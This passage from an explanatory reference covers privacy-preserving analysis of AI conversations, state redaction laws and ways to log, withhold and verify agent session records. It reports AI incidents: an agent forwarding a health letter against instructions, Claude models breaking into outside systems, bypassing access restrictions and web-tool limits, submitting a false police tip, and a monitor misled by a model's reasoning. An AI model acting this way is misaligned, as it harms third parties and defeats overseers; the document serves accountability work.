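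The last model never receives the conversations, so it can't copy names from them or follow instructions hidden in them. This guarantee avoids Clio's weak point, which was relying on a model to recognise private information.

### What Urania loses

Each noisy step uses part of the privacy allowance, and their ε values add up. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chats and checked how many of the topics found by their simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions.

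| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy limit | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to 300 at the strongest. The formal protection was also weak throughout. With ε at 5, the formula allows a 1% chance to rise to more than 99%, so the name "high privacy" overstates what this setting guarantees. Real leakage may be far lower, since the formula describes the worst case.

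AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to those of the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons. They judged how well a description fitted a conversation, which would not have revealed that whole topics were missing. They also gave both systems an average score below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence of whether either would be useful to a reviewer.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, at deliberately weak privacy settings. With Claude models and an ε of 25, 48% of the diagnoses the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At an ε of 50, 65% were correct. Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in a description, and the attacker could not tell which diagnoses were real.

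Google has since used Urania with a much stricter limit. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 groups without looking at any image or prompt, and left out groups with fewer than 50. The total ε was at most 0.04 and δ was zero, so a 1% chance could rise only to about 1.04%. The large random sample probably made this possible, because noise that would obscure a group of 50 conversations barely affects one of 5,000.

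The guarantee covers one conversation at a time. For someone with ten conversations in the sample, the limit on all of them together is ten times weaker, with an ε of 0.4. That is still strict, but if the ε for each conversation were 1, the total would be 10, and the same person would have almost no formal protection. Liu and colleagues left protection for whole users as an open problem.

### Private semantic plans

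*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) describes a method that protects all of a user's records together. The developer first fixes a list of concepts without looking at the private data. Software scores each record against the list, adds up each user's scores and caps the total to limit how much each user can contribute. It then adds noise and releases a "semantic plan", which contains the leading concepts and a noisy total for each. A language model writes the report from the plan alone, and a checking program rejects any claim that the plan does not support.

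Urania finds new groups each time it runs, so a group in one report may have no counterpart in the next. With a fixed list, a developer could report on "agent disclosed personal information" every quarter, and readers could compare the figures. But Clio and Urania can discover topics nobody expected, while a semantic plan can't include a concept missing from the list. If nobody had thought of an agent forwarding medical letters, the report might count the clinic session as ordinary office email.

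The checking program ensures that the report matches the plan, but it can't determine whether the plan describes the records correctly. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants. Conversations with AI systems are often longer and cover several subjects, so the results may not apply to them.

### Why a single dangerous conversation disappears

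These methods protect users by keeping any single conversation from standing out, which also hides a single dangerous one. With differential privacy, this conflict can be calculated. Suppose a developer uses it, with ε at 1 and δ at zero, to produce a warning whenever an agent has helped someone plan an attack. If the warning appears by mistake in 1% of analyses with no such conversation, it can appear in at most 2.7% of analyses with one. The developer would therefore miss the conversation more than 97% of the time, or almost 99% of the time at Google's ε of 0.04.

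A minimum group size has a similar effect. Suppose a developer analyses 250,000 sessions and publishes only groups of at least 50. In 30 of them, an agent forwarded a medical document against the user's instructions. If those sessions form their own group, the software drops it. If the software puts them in a group of 5,000 sessions about email, they make up 0.6% of it, and the group's description will probably not mention them. If there are 60 such sessions in the next quarter, they may appear as a group for the first time, and a reader could easily conclude that the fault was new.

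Sampling makes rare incidents even harder to find. If a fault occurs in one session in a million, a random sample of 250,000 sessions has a 78% chance of containing no example of it.

| Method | How it chooses topics | Main protection | What happens to a rare incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio for research | It finds them in the data | Minimum group sizes and model instructions | It is dropped or absorbed into a larger group |
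| Clio for safety | It finds them in the data | Access for a few authorised staff | It may appear in a small group that staff can trace |
| Urania | It finds them in the data | Noise and limits on each conversation | Noise hides it |
| Semantic plans | The developer fixes a list in advance | Noise and limits on each record or user | Noise hides it, even if the concept is on the list |

Even the safety version of Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", so a developer can't use an aggregate report to answer questions about a particular incident. The developer also needs filters that check individual conversations, random samples to estimate what the filters miss, and a procedure for opening individual records.

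Aggregate reports can still reveal common problems, such as an agent that often ignores instructions about confidentiality, or a new version that does so more than the old one. But like categorical privilege logs, they do not let a reader check a particular item.

### The pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which three outside groups used Clio, under its new name, to study how people use Claude (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, without seeing the conversations themselves.

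The researchers chose their own topics and wrote the questions that Claude would answer about each conversation. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions so the system could use them, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic says it did not steer the studies towards flattering findings. It paid for the analysis and ran it on its own servers.

Anthropic's staff then read every group description before releasing the results. Under the agreements, the company could review the material only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It told the researchers which descriptions it had changed or removed, briefly explained why, and published the totals.

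| Research group | Conversations studied | Groups changed or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most of the descriptions of misuse and withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This comes close to a categorical privilege log, with a reason for each withheld item and a figure for the total. But Anthropic's own research team made the final decision, and the researchers could not ask anyone independent for a second opinion. The Oxford figures also exclude one question because Anthropic removed all the results for it, suspecting that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

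The studies left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. For Claude Code, they included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The session with the clinic letter would not have qualified, because it took place in an employer's account. The studies may therefore underrepresent incidents involving workplace agents, which often have access to sensitive files.

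### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from them. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the software.

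Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, because many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will also make rare incidents harder to see. The specialists worked only from the published material, so they did not test the attack with planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

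### What the researchers could not verify

The researchers could not read the conversations, so they could not check whether Claude had answered their questions correctly. They had first tested the questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories in the actual studies. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are "hard to catch".

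If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and do not allow the answer "nothing", it will report a fault in every one, including those where nothing went wrong. Claude also tends to exaggerate when it describes groups of conversations. According to Anthropic, it may describe an assistant that agreed with a user as showing "uncritical sycophancy". The company warns researchers not to use these descriptions to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

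The original accuracy tests measured how well Clio identified topics. Anthropic says they do not support conclusions about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. The tests are therefore of limited use to a safety reviewer, who would usually be asking about behaviour.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's November paper, reports that 56% of the conversations with Claude that could be assessed involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. People led the work in 72% of conversations. Claude made the judgements behind both figures, and nobody outside Anthropic can compare those judgements with what the users wrote.

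METR partly checked its study of how much time programmers save with AI by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. Outside researchers could use the same approach in other studies if they have a separate set of cases with known answers. This would show how well Claude makes a certain kind of judgement, but not whether it judged a particular conversation correctly.

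The researchers also had to trust that Anthropic had drawn the sample at random and applied its exclusions as described. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who complains that there is "no independent source to corroborate" AI companies' usage reports. Outsiders controlled the questions in the pilot, but Anthropic still supplied the sampled conversations and the model that read them.

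## What to tell a reviewer about withheld records

Aggregate reports leave out individual sessions, so a reviewer investigating a particular incident has to ask for the session records. If the developer withholds some, it has to decide how to describe them. The closest rule in AI law covers the safety documents that California requires AI developers to publish.

### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer may redact these documents only where necessary for one of these purposes:

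- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law.

The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not define "character", but the word presumably means the kind of information removed. A sufficient notice might read: "We removed one paragraph about how we detect stolen passwords, because attackers could use it to avoid detection." The developer may say less if a full description would reveal the redacted information, since the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

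This rule covers documents that developers publish to comply with the Act's transparency section, not user logs. A developer that redacts two sentences about an incident from its transparency report must keep those sentences for five years, but the rule does not require it to keep the transcript they describe. The permitted grounds for redaction also fit user logs poorly because they do not include users' privacy. A developer would have to cite a federal or state law that forbids publication, and neither the GDPR nor a promise in a customer contract is such a law.

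Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents separately and privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Act does not require the developer to attach logs or list the records it has withheld. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full Act, includes a section that exempts these reports from public-records requests.

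The Act also provides no routine check on whether a redaction was necessary. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Act offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Unlike the opposing party in a lawsuit, a reader who doubts a redaction can't ask a judge to compare the notice with the missing text.

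### New York and Illinois

New York copied the rule almost word for word into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, and the law will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe redactions and the same five-year retention period.

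The original version would have given state officials more access. It would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", so a developer could not have withheld trade secrets from them on its own authority. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended section contains neither requirement. The original text is still online in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, and a reader could easily mistake it for the current law.

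New York can still enforce the rule. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A document with unexplained redactions is arguably not compliant. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state office that oversees the Act consider further publication requirements, so New York might be able to require more detailed notices without passing another law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November.

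Illinois is the third state to adopt this model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the redaction rule but adds an independent check. From 2028, large developers must give their annual auditor the unredacted version of everything they publish under the Act. Developers may require the auditor to read it on their premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the auditor may see more than the attorney general does.

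A California law passed in September 2026 should also make withheld records harder to ignore. AI auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, and their reports must describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" they had (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor can describe a gap only if the developer discloses it or the auditor finds it independently. These rules may change if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July that would impose its own transparency and audit duties and override new state obligations on the same subjects (MLex, 2026).

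### The fields of a withholding entry

A withholding entry for an AI log could start with the two things California requires, the character of the missing material and the justification for removing it. It needs more detail than a notice in a published report, because a reviewer may have to choose which of several hundred records to request. The twelve fields below are this reference's own list, based on the legal models and on what incident investigators need, and are not a standard. The middle column shows an invented entry for the session in which the agent forwarded the clinic letter.

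| Field | Entry for the clinic session | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | W-0417 | To request the session and recognise it in later lists |
| Time span | March 10, 2026, 9:40 to 9:46 | To place it before or after an update or another incident |
| Model version | Office agent 3.2, with the settings of March 2 | To see whether the fault is specific to one version |
| Kind of log | Full transcript with reasoning text | To judge whether it could explain what the agent did |
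| Length | 8 entries, about 900 words | To estimate the reading time and notice if a later copy is shorter |
| Tools used | Mail search, one call; mail forwarding, one call to 14 recipients | To see what the agent did |
| Ground for withholding | Health data in a letter the agent opened (GDPR, Article 9) | To test the claim and find out who could lift the restriction |
| Who decided | Head of privacy, March 20 | To question the decision and notice a conflict of interest |
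| Automated scan | The outgoing-mail filter checked the session and did not flag it | To learn whether the safeguards worked |
| Who has read it | Two safety staff, March 13 | To know whether a person has confirmed the description |
| Deletion date | September 30, 2026 | To ask for it in time |
| How to ask for access | Write to the head of privacy, who replies within ten working days | To begin a challenge |

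The identifier should be random. An account number would lead straight to the user, and even a scrambled email address can be unsafe. If the developer scrambles it with a public formula, anyone with a list of addresses can run them through the same formula and look for a match.

The model version field needs an exact date because developers often change a system without renaming it. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and found that the new version flattered users excessively. The model's behavior in withheld conversations from April 24 and April 26 could therefore have different explanations. The field should also identify the system prompt. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led the chatbot to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations.

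A developer may be unable to fill in these fields if it did not record the information at the time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the chatbot the customer used, what settings were active and who approved its release. Companies often scatter these details across configuration files, test records and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose keeping them in one chronological record that includes each approval or exception and the reasons for it.

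Tool names can reveal a serious problem even if the developer withholds everything else. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A reviewer who saw remote access listed among the tools in an entry would know that this kind of damage was possible. Listing the tools the agent had but didn't use would also help, because having more access than a task requires can itself contribute to an incident.

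In each entry, the developer should cite the specific rule or contract that justifies withholding the record and state whose interest the withholding protects. If the developer is protecting its own trade secrets, it should say so and not claim user privacy. The reviewer also needs to know who decided to withhold the record, because a decision by the manager of the product that failed deserves more scrutiny than one by a privacy officer. If software made the decision, the developer should name the software and the person who approved its use.

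"No flag" can mean that a scan found nothing, failed, or never ran, so the entry should record which. It should also record what the scan was meant to detect, since a filter for cyberattacks could pass the clinic session.

The field that lists who has read the session is like the list of recipients in a lawyer's privilege log. If nobody has read the session, the ground for withholding it may depend entirely on a label that software assigned. If dozens of employees have read it, the developer will struggle to argue that one more reader, bound by confidentiality, would seriously harm the user.

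### A week of agent sessions

Suppose a developer's agents complete 200,000 sessions in the week of October 5, 2026, and its automated scan flags 6,000 of them. A reviewer asks for every flagged session. The developer supplies 5,400 with the users' text masked. It withholds 450, of which 300 contain sensitive personal data and 150 fall under customer contracts that forbid disclosure. It has only the flags for the remaining 150 because it did not retain the text.

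A bad entry would say "450 records, privacy." It combines two grounds that the reviewer would have to challenge differently, since a customer could waive its contract but not the rights of people whose health data appears in a session. It also leaves out the 150 sessions with no text, so the reviewer would think that 7.5% of the flagged sessions were unavailable instead of 10%. The entry wouldn't help the reviewer decide which sessions to ask about, and it wouldn't show that some will soon be gone.

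The developer could replace it with three categorical entries, each covering a group of similar sessions.

| Field | Sensitive personal data | Customer contracts | Text not retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and number | A-41, 300 sessions | B-41, 150 sessions | C-41, 150 sessions |
| Time span | October 5 to 11 | October 5 to 11 | October 5 to 11 |
| Model version | 3.2 in 260 sessions, 3.1 in 40 | 3.2 in all | 3.2 in 110, 3.1 in 40 |
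| Kind of log | Full transcripts | Full transcripts | Time, version and flag only |
| Length | 4 to 310 entries, median 22 | 9 to 1,200 entries, median 85 | Unknown |
| Main tool used | Mail in 220, files in 50, browser in 30 | Code in 90, database in 45, mail in 15 | Not recorded |
| Ground | Health or other sensitive data that would identify someone even after masking | Contracts with four customers, one of which accounts for 120 sessions | None: these customers have zero data retention |
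| Who decided | Software, under a rule the head of privacy approved | Legal department | Sales and legal departments, when they agreed the contracts |
| Scan result | 270 flags for disclosing personal information, 30 for ignoring an instruction | 138 flags for trying a blocked command, 12 for misusing a password | 60 flags for disclosing personal information, 90 for trying a blocked command |
| Who has read it | Privacy staff read 60; nobody has read the other 240 | Nobody at the developer | Nobody at the developer |
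| Deletion date | April 12, 2027 | November 4 to 10, 2026 | Text never stored; flags deleted on April 12, 2027 |
| How to ask for access | Apply to the head of privacy to read on site | Ask the legal department, which will contact the customer | Ask the customers for any logs they kept |

The reviewer can now see which requests are urgent. The developer will start deleting the contract sessions on November 4, so the reviewer should ask it to preserve them before arguing about access. One customer accounts for 120 of the 150, so a single permission could give the reviewer access to all 120.

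The scan results also show where the missing records matter most. Suppose 1,080 of the 5,400 supplied sessions are flagged for disclosing personal information. The three groups contain another 330, so the reviewer cannot read 23% of the sessions with this flag, compared with 10% of all flagged sessions. The share is higher because the developer is most likely to withhold sessions with sensitive data, and an agent is most likely to disclose something sensitive in those same sessions.

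The unavailable sessions affect any estimate the reviewer makes. Suppose the reviewer finds that the agent ignored a user's instruction in 54 of the 5,400 sessions they read, or 1%. If the 600 unavailable sessions were similar, they would add about six more, but the developer did not choose them at random. Without further evidence, the total could be anywhere from 54 to 654, which is between 0.9% and 10.9% of the flagged sessions. Reading a random sample of the 300 sensitive sessions on site would narrow this range considerably.

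The developer also needs to explain what it masked in the 5,400 sessions it supplied, because masking is a form of withholding. It could label each gap, for example "user text, 40 words, medical", as US agencies mark their deletions on released records. The reviewer should also receive the total number of sessions, 200,000, and confirmation that the scan ran on all of them. If the scan failed on 20,000 sessions, the number of flags would be too low.

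Three group entries cost far less than 450 separate ones. At the $25 per document in the Tennessee privilege case, separate entries would cost $11,250 a week, or $585,000 a year. But grouping makes it harder to spot a session that does not belong in its group. The developer could reduce this problem by attaching an automatically generated line for each session, with its identifier, time, version, tools and flag.

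### When the description exposes the user

The main objection to detail like these extra lines is that the metadata can itself expose a user. Suppose an administrator at the worker's company sees the entry for the clinic session and searches the mail server's records for a message sent to 14 people between 9:40 and 9:46 on March 10. There is probably only one. The server's records show who sent it, and the entry shows that it contained health data.

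Details that seem harmless separately can identify someone in combination. Suppose each line in the October example gives the session's hour (one of 168), model version (one of two), combination of tools (one of 20) and length range (one of ten). That makes 67,200 possible descriptions for 200,000 sessions, or an average of about three sessions each. Most people use common tools during working hours, so someone who used an unusual tool at three in the morning could easily be the only match.

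**Coarser times.** If the developer gives the day instead of the hour, there are only 2,800 possible descriptions, with an average of 71 sessions each, but the reviewer loses the order of events within each day. If 40 agents tried the same blocked command within ten minutes, they may have been working together or following the same malicious instruction, but if the log gives only the date, they could look like 40 unrelated failures. The reviewer also can't tell whether a session took place before or after an update released that day, unless the developer adds "before the update" or "after the update" to each line.

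The other fields can be less exact too. "More than ten recipients" would make the forwarded message harder to find than "14 recipients", and the reviewer would still know that the agent had sent it to many people. "Sensitive personal data" reveals less than "health data". Article 9 of the GDPR applies to both, so the reviewer loses little if the claim rests on it, but they can no longer tell whether the agent mishandles medical documents in particular.

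**Categorical entries.** The developer could supply only the three group entries, without the separate lines. An outsider would then learn that 300 sessions contained sensitive data but not when any one of them took place. The reviewer could no longer challenge a particular session or notice that one was in the wrong group. Grouping also doesn't protect anyone if the group is very small. If only one session in a week came under a customer contract, the group entry would describe a single customer's work. The developer could combine several weeks until the group was large enough, but the reviewer would wait longer for the information, and some sessions might pass their deletion date in the meantime.

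**A fuller version for a trusted reviewer.** Most readers could receive the group entries, while a reviewer with a duty of confidentiality sees exact times and a line for each session. The developer could require the reviewer to read the lines on its premises and limit copying, restrictions modeled on Illinois's rules for auditors. This option preserves the most evidence, but the restrictions slow the work. A reviewer who can't copy the lines may be unable to search them for patterns with independent software. The reviewer also can't show the evidence to anyone else, so other readers have to trust the reviewer's account.

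The developer would also have to decide which reviewer to trust, and might prefer one who asks few difficult questions. Even a suitable reviewer may be unable to receive everything, because the GDPR may cover the separate lines too, and the US Stored Communications Act, if it applies, restricts what a regulator can obtain.

Whichever remedy the developer chooses, it should say in the entry what it has made less exact and why. For example, it could write, "We give dates without times because exact times could identify users. An approved reviewer may see the exact times on site." Otherwise the reviewer can't tell whether the developer removed the times to protect users or never recorded them. California's rule has this weakness, because a developer may shorten its description of a redaction to protect a secret without saying so.

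## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

A developer can write a withholding entry only for a record it knows it has. If 3,000 sessions never reached the log store, the list would mislead the reviewer even if every entry were accurate. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when a search of its own evaluation records missed some of them.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

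On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a Claude model tries to break into a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, had been misconfigured to allow it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

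Anthropic published these results on July 30. To save time, it had relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic scanned the set and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

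Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start.

| Search | Which transcripts it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet | Three incidents |
| August | The set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident |
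| Published September 9 | About 481 million; software looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged | The same four incidents, and none of similar or greater severity |

In July, Anthropic had no complete list of which runs had connected to the internet. It selected transcripts based on what it believed about their internet access, even though the incidents had happened because such a belief was wrong. The wider search started with a much larger pool and looked for public network addresses and web addresses in the text, so it depended less on knowing how each test was set up.

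Better routine monitoring might have exposed the problem earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As The Next Web points out, a company's duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it, so a poor inventory can also delay the report.

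Even a search of 481 million transcripts can miss things. It found the four known incidents again, but that is a useful test only of whether it can find similar ones. An AI system that reads transcripts can also be misled by them. When Anthropic tried a separate monitor on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning text described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning text removed, it flagged about 50%.

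### The October disclosure and the false police tip

Anthropic next looked at tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

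The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

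The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article from an automated news site, says the police statement also mentions September 28, apparently the day Anthropic found the tip. If so, Anthropic took 72 days to find it and nine to report it. The review had started with cybersecurity tests five days after the tip, but the transcript came from an ordinary web task, and even the wider search was mainly for break-ins.

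Anthropic explained some of the omissions in its October report. It did not name the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave fewer details for the same reason. But *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the report did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour was or how thoroughly Anthropic had searched. The review was still under way, and Anthropic said it would report new cases.

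### Comparing counts from independent systems

A reviewer can begin by checking that the counts add up. In the October example, the developer supplied 5,400 flagged sessions, withheld 450 and had no text for 150, which accounts for all 6,000 that its scan flagged. Adding the 194,000 unflagged sessions gives the total of 200,000. But if all these figures come from the same log store, they omit any session that never reached it.

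The reviewer therefore needs a count from a system that would not fail at the same time or for the same reason.

| Separate record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Customer sessions that the log store lost | Internal tests that nobody pays for |
| Model servers' request counts | Use of the model that no transcript explains | Which requests belong to the same session |
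| Mail server's records | Messages that agents sent without a matching transcript | Sessions that did not use mail |
| Network logs | Runs that reached the internet when they should not have | Most of what the agent did over an encrypted connection |
| A customer's or test partner's own list | Runs missing from the developer's list | Runs that the other company failed to record |

Suppose the billing system shows 203,000 sessions. The extra 3,000 might be harmless, for example if the system bills a restarted session twice. Sorting them by hour, customer and model version would help explain them. If 2,700 fall between two and four o'clock on October 8, a log server probably failed. If all 3,000 involve one version of the agent, the reviewer should ask for a fuller explanation.

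Reconciliation should compare the two systems' session identifiers as well as their totals. If the log store lost 500 sessions and recorded another 500 twice, its total would still be correct. Neither comparison requires anyone to read a user's text, so reconciliation intrudes on privacy much less than reading samples does.

Two counts aren't independent if one system copies its figures from the other. The reviewer should find out where each figure comes from and, if possible, watch someone run the query. In July Anthropic could have compared its list of runs with Irregular's, or with network logs, and might have found the missing set weeks earlier. It acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

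### Fingerprints that reveal changes

Matching counts do not show that the developer has left each record unchanged. To show that, a developer can use a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint, or recover a text from its fingerprint except by guessing.

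The session with the clinic letter ended at 9:46 on March 10. Suppose the logging system immediately calculated the transcript's fingerprint and deposited it with an outside auditor. The developer later included the same fingerprint in withholding entry W-0417. If a dispute arises in September, someone with authority to open the transcript can calculate the fingerprint again. If the new fingerprint matches the deposited one, the text has not changed since March 10, and the reviewer can know this without reading the letter.

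If the developer waited until March 20, when its head of privacy decided to withhold the session, a match would not rule out changes made during the previous ten days. By then, safety staff had read the transcript and a manager had asked the company's lawyer about it.

If a text is short or predictable, such as the name of a treatment, someone could identify it by calculating the fingerprints of likely texts and looking for a match. The system can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and storing the number with the text.

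Giving each of the transcript's eight entries its own fingerprint also helps. The developer could then disclose the two tool calls with their random numbers and withhold the letter. The reviewer could confirm that the tool calls were unaltered, and a judge or other neutral person could later do the same for the letter.

Fingerprints could also make logs held by customers more trustworthy. If the AI developer kept a fingerprint of each session and the customer kept the text, an investigator could check whether the customer had handed over the original. The developer would probably need consent from customers with zero data retention, because it would be storing something derived from their conversations.

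### Hash chains

Separate fingerprints do not reveal a missing record if the developer deletes the fingerprint too. A hash chain links the records in order, so that each link depends on all the earlier ones:

link 3 = hash(link 2 + fingerprint of record 3)

If someone changes, removes or inserts a record, that link and all the later ones no longer match. The developer could still recalculate the whole chain after making the change. To prevent this, it can publish the latest link every day or send it to an outside auditor or regulator. The recipient learns nothing about the conversations, but the developer can no longer change records made before the latest link was shared without being caught. It could still rewrite records made since then, up to a day's worth.

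A chain also can't reveal a session that never entered it, so the developer still needs to compare counts. The developer should record which hash function it used, so that it can add new fingerprints if researchers find a weakness in that function.

### When a user's text must be erased

Suppose the worker asks the developer to erase the clinic session and the developer has no valid reason to refuse. Because the chain is built from fingerprints, the developer can delete the text and the random number but keep the fingerprint, and every link can still be checked. Without the random number, nobody can use the fingerprint to test guesses about the text. If each link had been calculated from the full text instead, nobody could check the link for that session after the deletion, and a lawful erasure might look like tampering.

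The developer should then add a new record to the chain stating that it erased session W-0417 at the user's request. The record should say when this happened and who approved it, but not name the user. The developer should also delete any link between the fingerprint and the worker's account, because the fingerprint may otherwise still count as personal data. An investigator could later confirm that the session had existed and when the developer erased it, but not what was in it.

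Some developers may prefer to encrypt each user's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the user asks for erasure. Destroying the key also makes backup copies unreadable, which can be easier than finding and deleting them all. But the encrypted text still exists, and someone could read it if a copy of the key survived or the encryption later failed.

A developer could also erase an embarrassing transcript and falsely label the erasure a "user request". The reviewer should check whether erasures increased after an incident and compare a sample of them with the requests users sent.

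### Sampling the withheld sessions

A fingerprint can show that a withheld record is unchanged, but not that the developer was right to withhold it. To check that, someone has to read at least some of the records. Suppose an independent reader opens 100 of the 450 withheld sessions, chosen at random, and finds that the developer had a valid reason in every case. Even then, up to about 3% of the withheld sessions, or some 13, could be wrongly withheld.

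This estimate comes from the "rule of three". If a fraction p of the sessions is wrongly withheld, the chance of finding none of them in a random sample of n is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is usually set where this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a sample of 100, the limit is 3%. The rule slightly overestimates the limit here because the sample covers more than a fifth of the sessions, and an exact calculation gives 11 records instead of 13.

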